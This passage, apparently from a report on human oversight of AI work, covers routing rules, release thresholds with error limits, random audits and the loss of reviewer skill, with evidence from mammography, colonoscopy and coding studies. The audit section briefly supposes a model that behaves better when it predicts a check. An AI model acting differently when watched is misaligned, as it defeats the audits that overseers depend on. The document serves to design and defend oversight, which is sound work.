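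Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy across all 1,918 to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

A later round made that explanation more plausible. By then, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing with these raters reached 90.3%, and the quotations no longer made a measurable difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, now lowered people's accuracy overall. Help that suits new reviewers can therefore make experienced ones less accurate, so an organisation should retest the help as its reviewers improve.

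### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can counter anchoring on the AI's answer by hiding it until the reviewer commits to their own, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which forcing people to think analytically reduced over-reliance on AI. According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing has reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations have in tasks with a single decision.

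Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people in the earlier work often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. A doctor in a busy clinic might type any answer just to see the AI's.

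Judging first also uses up most of the time that AI could save, because the reviewer does the task before checking the AI's answer. It is a poor fit for drafted letters, because a draft is useful only if the doctor starts from it. It suits short judgements such as a diagnosis or a score, especially in doubtful cases that a person would have to think through anyway. It also gives the organisation two independent answers, so it can send disagreements to a third person.

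### Automating the confident cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines whether people should see any of the cases on which the AI is confident. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a calibrated probability, *x*, that each statement was true. An AI that picks the more likely answer is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers used data from 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements, to estimate V(*x*), a person's chance of being right after seeing the probability.

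The best rule is to automate a case when the AI's chance of being right is higher than V(*x*):

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | Person who sees the probability | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

When the AI was confident, people did worse than it did, even though they could have copied its answer. The main reason was that they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. They also worked less carefully when the AI was sure, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true.

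The researchers then tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new participants. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, people judged only cases with a probability of roughly 33% to 69%, or 40% to 67% if they did not see the probability.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judge everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
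| People judge everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest and see the probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Nearly all the benefit came from deciding who handled each case. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

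These people relied on the AI too little, while those in Jain and colleagues' experiments relied on it too much. The two results are compatible because they concern different cases. Agarwal and colleagues found under-reliance where the AI was confident, and Jain and colleagues found over-reliance where it was unconfident and the verdicts people saw were wrong 40% of the time. Both results are reasons to have people review only the unconfident cases, without seeing the AI's verdict. Professionals may behave differently from online participants. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists judged their own ability well but gave the AI's advice too little weight.

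People have less to add when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues combined their estimate of V(*x*) with probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. The best rule would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%. If people judged every statement and saw the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These are predictions, since nobody repeated the experiment with the newer model. They are also limited by the answer key, which the researchers found to be wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors they examined.

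### A release rule with a guaranteed error limit

An organisation that automates confident cases still has to choose a cut-off. Cho and Sun, whose workflow pairs an AI that answers with one that scores the answers, set the cut-off by having experts judge a sample first. The procedure is as follows:

1. The organisation chooses an error limit for released answers, such as 5%, and an acceptable risk of picking a rule that breaks it, such as 10%.
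2. It lists candidate rules. Cho and Sun combined three minimum scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) with limits of one to ten rounds, which gives 30 rules.
3. It runs the workflow on pilot tasks and assigns each task one of the minimum scores at random. The workflow stops at the first answer that reaches that score.
4. An expert judges each answer that passes, until the planned number of judgements is complete.
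5. For each rule, the organisation calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 5%. If this is very unlikely, it approves the rule.
6. It adopts the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, every task goes to a person.

With *n* judged answers and no errors, the probability in step 5 is 0.95^*n*. A single rule tested at the 10% level would need 45 judged answers with no errors to pass. Testing 30 rules makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so Cho and Sun set a stricter standard for each. A rule that allows all ten rounds is sure to pass if its step 5 probability is at most about 1.1%, which takes 88 judged answers with no errors or 128 with one.

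They tried the method on questions about company accounts, with a 5% limit, and repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of judgements. The workflow could release answers to an average of 2.50% of new questions without review after 1,000 judgements, and 24.17% after 5,000. In both cases, about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

The average combines all-or-nothing results. One rule, which required a perfect score within ten rounds, released 25% of the questions. With 1,000 judgements, the method approved this rule in only 3 of the 30 repetitions and released nothing in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved the rule in 29. The AI was equally good throughout, and the extra judgements only added evidence that it could be trusted. The method needed many judgements because most of them concerned answers that had passed the two looser cut-offs.

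Simpler rules that used no expert judgements did not work. Cho and Sun also tried releasing answers after three or five high scores in a row. With cut-offs of 0.90 or 0.95, this released answers to 77% to 87% of the questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of those answers were wrong. With a cut-off of 1.00, it released answers to at most 1.3% of the questions.

The number of judgements needed depends heavily on how far the AI's error rate is below the limit. In one simulation, a workflow five percentage points below the limit needed 600 judgements to reach its automation target reliably, while one that was one point below needed 16,300. On a set of harder financial questions, 800 judgements were too few to approve any rule at a 5% limit, even though the strictest rule had an error rate of about 1.5%.

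A small firm may never recover this effort. After experts have made 5,000 judgements, the workflow releases one answer in four, so it has to handle about 20,000 more questions to release 5,000 answers, as many as the experts judged. The method makes most sense for large volumes of similar work.

The method treats the experts' verdicts as correct, so if the experts miss half of the errors in the pilot, a true error rate of 10% will look like 5%. Cho and Sun's study does not include this problem because they used a benchmark's answers, which they corrected, instead of live experts.

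### When the guarantee lapses

The calculation assumes that later tasks come from the same mix as the pilot tasks and that the workflow stays the same. Suppose 1% of released answers to simple questions and 12% of those to complicated questions are wrong. If complicated questions make up a tenth of the released answers, the overall error rate is 2.1%, which is within a 5% limit. If a new client raises the share of complicated questions to half, the overall rate rises to 6.5%, even though the system has not changed. The limit also applies only to the average, so 12% of the answers released to people with complicated questions were wrong even when the overall rate was within the limit.

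Changing the model can change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. A hospital that sends top-scoring images to extra readers would therefore be applying a different rule after the update without having decided to. An organisation that updates its model should repeat the pilot, even if the new model is better. If a vendor updates the model without notice, the organisation may not know that its guarantee no longer holds.

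### One radiologist or two

The best evidence on routing in real work comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there, though Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. In the trial, one radiologist read images that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

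*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. Workload and detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

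| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading work | 44% less | |

The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out a 20% increase but does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount and specificity stayed the same, so radiologists did not find the extra cancers simply by flagging more people.

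MASAI does not show how much of the benefit came from routing, because every comparison combines routing with the AI's marks, which may have helped radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have missed. The marks could also have done some harm, since readers in the eye-tracking experiment at Nottingham missed more cancers when the AI left them unmarked. If that also happened in Sweden, the benefits outweighed the harm.

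The rule also assigns the extra reader by how suspicious an image looks to the AI, rather than by how confident the AI is. The images it rates most suspicious score 10 and get the extra reader because a missed cancer does so much harm. At least one person reads every image, so the trial does not support releasing low-scoring images unread. The trial covered one country and one AI product. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the accuracy of such systems varies so much between studies that a new screening programme has to test one locally before relying on it.

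*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists judged images without seeing the AI's result. Two radiologists read each image, and the AI was an independent third reader. If its score was high enough, the case went to a conference of radiologists even when neither reader had flagged it. This design prevents the AI from swaying the two readers, but both still have to read every image, so it offers none of MASAI's saving.

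### Confident errors

Routing by confidence doesn't catch the errors that the AI makes with higher confidence. In Jain and colleagues' data, about 125 of the AI's 1,638 higher-confidence verdicts were wrong, and under their rule nobody would have seen them. Even when people had quotations to help them, they and the AI together got about 167 sentences wrong, so three quarters of the remaining errors were in the part that no person checked. If people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, overall accuracy would still have reached only 93.5%.

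Mammography has a similar gap. In the comparison of two software versions, about 55% of interval cancers had scored below 10, so under MASAI's rule only one reader would have reviewed those images. Some of these cancers were probably not visible at the time, so a second reader would not have found them.

The AI's own confidence cannot reveal these errors, because the AI is confident when it makes them. Gorbett and Jana describe a model that confidently gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. A second model rated "1942" as improbable, which is a reason to send the answer to a person. For one pair of models on the multiple-choice test, the first model's uncertainty was no better than guessing at separating wrong answers from right ones. The second model rated wrong answers as less probable than right ones about 90% of the time.

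The second model only reads the answer, so an organisation can afford to run this check on every output. The check was less useful on trivia questions, where the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better guide. Two models trained on similar text may have learned the same false claim, and then neither will flag it.

### Random audits

The remedy for errors that no signal flags is to check a random sample of released outputs. Every output, including those the AI rates as certain, needs a known chance of selection. A reviewer who examined 100 of the 1,638 confident verdicts would expect to find seven or eight errors. If they found eight, the true error rate would probably lie between about 4% and 15%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would show that the confident verdicts were far from perfect.

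Finding rare errors takes much larger audits. If 1% of outputs are faulty, an auditor has to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. At 0.1%, the number is about 3,000. An auditor who finds no faults in 100 outputs can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3%, which may be acceptable for appointment letters but not for prescriptions.

An organisation can audit more heavily where mistakes would do the most harm. Suppose a clinic releases 5,000 replies a month without review, of which 500 mention medicines. It audits 10% of the replies that mention medicines and finds two faults among 50. It audits 2% of the other 4,500 and finds one fault among 90. Each fault represents about ten in the first group and about 50 in the second, so the clinic can estimate that about 70 replies, or 1.4%, are faulty. The estimate is rough because 50 of the 70 come from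 a single finding.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they catch a share *c* of the faulty outputs and reject a share *f* of the correct ones, the clinic can correct for this:

true error rate = (share rejected − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

If an auditor has a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, and rejects 10% of the outputs, the true error rate is about 7.4%. The clinic can measure *c* and *f* with planted test cases. Because it audits so few outputs, it can also check them much more thoroughly than in everyday review, for example by having two doctors each read the whole patient record.

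Audits can also show when a release rule no longer holds. If the true fault rate is within a 5% limit, there is less than a 3% chance that a random sample of 100 will contain ten or more faults, so the clinic should suspend the rule and investigate if it finds that many. A clinic that runs this test every month should expect an occasional false alert.

An audit after release finds a mistake only after the patient has received the reply. It therefore protects later patients more than that one, and it cannot replace review before an irreversible action. The clinic should also draw the audit sample after the AI has finished its work, without involving the AI. That way, a model that behaves better when it predicts a check would have no information about which replies the auditor will read.

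## Keeping reviewers able to judge

Routing rules, approvals and audits all rely on people who can recognise a fault. People learn much of that skill by producing the work themselves. A junior lawyer who drafts leases finds out which clauses cause trouble, partly by getting them wrong and having a senior colleague send them back. If AI writes the drafts, the junior may review leases for years without learning this, and the senior may slowly forget it. Mitchell and colleagues sum up the worry as "oversight degrades the overseer". They trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that as automation takes over more of operators' work, they lose the skills they need to step in.

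### Three problems that look alike

A reviewer who misses a fault after years of working with AI has not necessarily lost any skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish lost competence from not following the current case and from deferring to the machine. Suppose a doctor sends a drafted reply that overlooks a dangerous interaction between two drugs. The doctor may not have opened the chart, and so may not know that the patient takes both. The doctor may know this but assume that the software would have warned of a problem. Or the doctor may have forgotten that the drugs interact.

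A doctor who has lost track of the case would be helped by time with the chart, and one who defers to the draft would be helped by not seeing it at first. A doctor who has forgotten the interaction needs practice or training. To detect lost competence, an organisation has to test people without the AI, on cases they have had time to study, and compare the results with their earlier scores.

### Colonoscopy without AI

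The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark suspected growths, then used it on some days and not on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

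In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, no better than their rate without it a few months earlier.

Sánchez found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. But the study compares two periods, and the software was not the only thing that changed between them:

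- Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that doctors may have had less time or been more tired.
- Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain.
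- The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average even when nobody's skill has changed.
- The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. Doctors who hurry may miss more.

Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. To rule out other trends over time, they also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in a few months, which counts against rapid deskilling too. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy also hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

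A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
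|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval includes a modest loss but excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69.

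Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. An effect that fades quickly looks more like reliance on the software than lost skill. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. And the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

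AI may even help trainees learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of doctors who had trained with AI, though they compared only six doctors.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Software that marks a growth still leaves the doctor to do the examination, but an assistant that can do the whole task may leave a beginner with much less to learn from. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

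According to InfoQ (2026), the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI users were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code rely on. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

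| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
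| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The best and the fastest groups both had the AI write their code, but only the best group then asked how it worked. The groups are very small, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may have been more eager to learn. Random assignment supports only the overall 17-point gap.

The trial covers about an hour of learning, so it cannot show what happens to professionals over years. Long-term effects are also hard to measure from everyday records. For example, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored far higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so AI may not explain the gap.

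### How a better checker can weaken the reserve

Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers, who must work alone when the checker is unavailable. The organisation decides how much routine work the reviewers keep doing by hand for practice and how much training to give them. It aims to minimise the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. In the model, reviewers' skill fades by 15% per period unless practice or training replaces it.

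The table shows the outcome for three checkers after a long spell without failures, with the false-alarm rate held at 5%:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Catch rate while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

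The organisation with the best checker gives its reviewers no routine practice, and when the failure begins they catch barely a fifth of the errors. It starts retraining them immediately and has nearly caught up after ten periods.

The reviewers and the checker both supply evidence about whether an output is faulty, and extra evidence helps less the more there already is. In the model, this evidence adds up in units of d′ squared, where d′ measures how well someone can tell faulty outputs from good ones. Suppose the reviewers have the low level of skill that the organisation with the best checker maintains, and training could add one unit. That unit would raise the catch rate from 53% to 64% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the best. During a failure, it would raise the catch rate from 21.5% to 37%, but failures are too rare to justify much training.

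This can happen even when no one is careless. The organisation in the example foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. It is also better off overall, missing 8.8% of errors in the long run, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. An attacker who could choose when to introduce an error would wait for a failure, so the low long-run average would offer little protection.

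Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real organisations. The result depends on three main assumptions:

- The checker can substitute for human skill. If a better checker made experts more useful, for example by finding oddities that only an expert could interpret, the organisation might train them more.
- Skill fades without practice. The Norwegian trial gives some reason to doubt this for colonoscopy, at least over the periods it covered.
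- The organisation notices the failure immediately. If the checker fails silently, nobody starts retraining, and the low catch rate lasts longer.

An organisation could require a minimum level of reviewer skill instead of minimising its average cost. In the illustration, keeping enough skill to catch half of the errors during any failure raises costs by about 15% with the best checker and adds nothing with the other two. The organisation could also have reviewers reject more readily during a failure. The organisation with the best checker would initially catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% if it accepted false alarms on 20% of correct outputs instead of 5%.

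Retraining people once the checker fails does not protect the decisions they make before the training helps. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to help, the organisation has to start with 37% more skill than the minimum it needs.

### The supply of senior reviewers

Gan describes a slower version of the problem that could affect whole professions. Today's senior reviewers were hired as juniors years ago, so a cut in junior hiring reduces the number of senior reviewers only after a long delay.

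Suppose a profession has 100 senior reviewers. Each year 5% of them leave, and five people who started as juniors ten years earlier replace them. If firms now halve their junior hiring because AI does the drafting, there will still be 100 senior reviewers in ten years. The number then falls to about 80 over the next ten years and eventually approaches 50. Firms that restore hiring when they first notice the shortage have to wait ten more years for the new juniors to become senior. The newer reviewers may also be less skilled, because they did less of the work themselves as juniors.

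Gan states that this prediction is untested. There are some signs of the first step in payroll data Gan cites, where employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% in relative terms after late 2022. But another study Gan cites suggests that remote work may explain much of the apparent effect of AI on hiring, and Gan's own test of employment by age found no effect. Even a clear fall in junior hiring would not show that the next generation of reviewers will be too small or too unskilled, since better tools may reduce how many reviewers firms need.

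### Remedies and their costs

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". But some professions have long required practice. Gan and Gan describe US rules that require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also practise specified emergencies and take an operating test every year.

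Some evidence supports requiring recent practice. In a study of 126 airline pilots cited by Gan and Gan, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well a pilot flew a manual approach. But a quota can preserve the wrong skill. Pilots who rely on automation seem to keep their hand control better than the thinking that manual flight requires, and a few landings may do little to maintain that thinking. Quotas are also easy to neglect. The US aviation regulator encouraged more manual flying in 2013, but government auditors reported in 2016 that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew manually. The reactor rules are a better model for reviewers because they require a test as well as a minimum amount of practice.

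Organisations can test reviewers by planting errors in AI drafts, then tell them which ones they missed. This also gives reviewers practice and makes errors less rare in the drafts they check. Testing the same people with and without the AI's help can show whether they miss errors because they defer to the AI or because they have lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

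One test is too imprecise to show a gradual decline. With 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, a reviewer who appears to catch 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate could have a true catch rate between about 31% and 69%. Combining results across a team or over several tests gives a better estimate. Planted errors test only whether people catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and the organisation must remove every one before the work goes out. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing any better.

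A firm can also reserve some first drafts for people. If AI saves experts 23% of their time, as in the study that reused the GDPval tasks, doing one task in ten without AI reduces the saving to about 21%. That loss is small, although juniors may need much longer than experts to write a draft. The reserved tasks should include difficult ones, since practice on easy letters may not prepare anyone to judge a hard case.

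Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest a version for doctoral students, who would write their own summary of the literature, compare it with an AI-assisted one and defend their choices to a supervisor. Simulated cases could also replace some real work. Gan and Gan propose testing whether any of this preserves skill by introducing a checker to different teams in random order, regularly testing the teams without it, and giving extra training to some of them at random.

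Another remedy is to require people to explain work that AI helped them produce. For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper to have a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both still use AI.

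At least one author prepares the video and so has a reason to understand the paper, much like the programmers who questioned the AI about its code. But an author could rehearse a script written by AI, and a clear explanation does not show that a proof is correct or that the author could find a mistake in another proof. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but they would take up the time of experts, who are already scarce. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026. Even ten minutes of questions for each would take about 280 hours of an examiner's time.

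### Skills that people can let go

Preserving a skill is not always worthwhile. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has another independent check or can postpone the decision, suspend the service, or bring in outside experts in time. A clinic whose drafting software fails can leave routine replies until the next day, but a doctor whose detection software fails halfway through a colonoscopy may have to continue without it.

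People may also need to keep only part of a skill. Shen and Tamkin expect that, as AI coding tools spread, remembering function syntax will matter less than designing whole systems. They still consider debugging crucial, because people need it to detect errors in AI-written code. But people may learn to find errors by writing code, so a training programme that drops coding practice should check that its students can still debug.

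Mitchell and colleagues are more reluctant to let skills go. They doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because agents are changing too quickly and because a person has to follow and authorise a series of actions rather than evaluate a set of results. They also reject the view that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because it relies on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

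The comparison with search engines shows that overseeing agents is harder, but not that experienced people permanently lose the ability to do it. Mitchell and colleagues' reply supports the claim of permanent loss with self-reports and with brain recordings made while people wrote essays with AI, neither of which measures whether a trained reviewer still catches errors. The Norwegian trial measured unaided performance and found no clear decline. Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case that beginners may never acquire the skill, and Shen and Tamkin's randomised trial provides some support for this concern. An organisation with a limited training budget should therefore spend it first on junior staff, and on errors that neither a second check nor a delay would stop.
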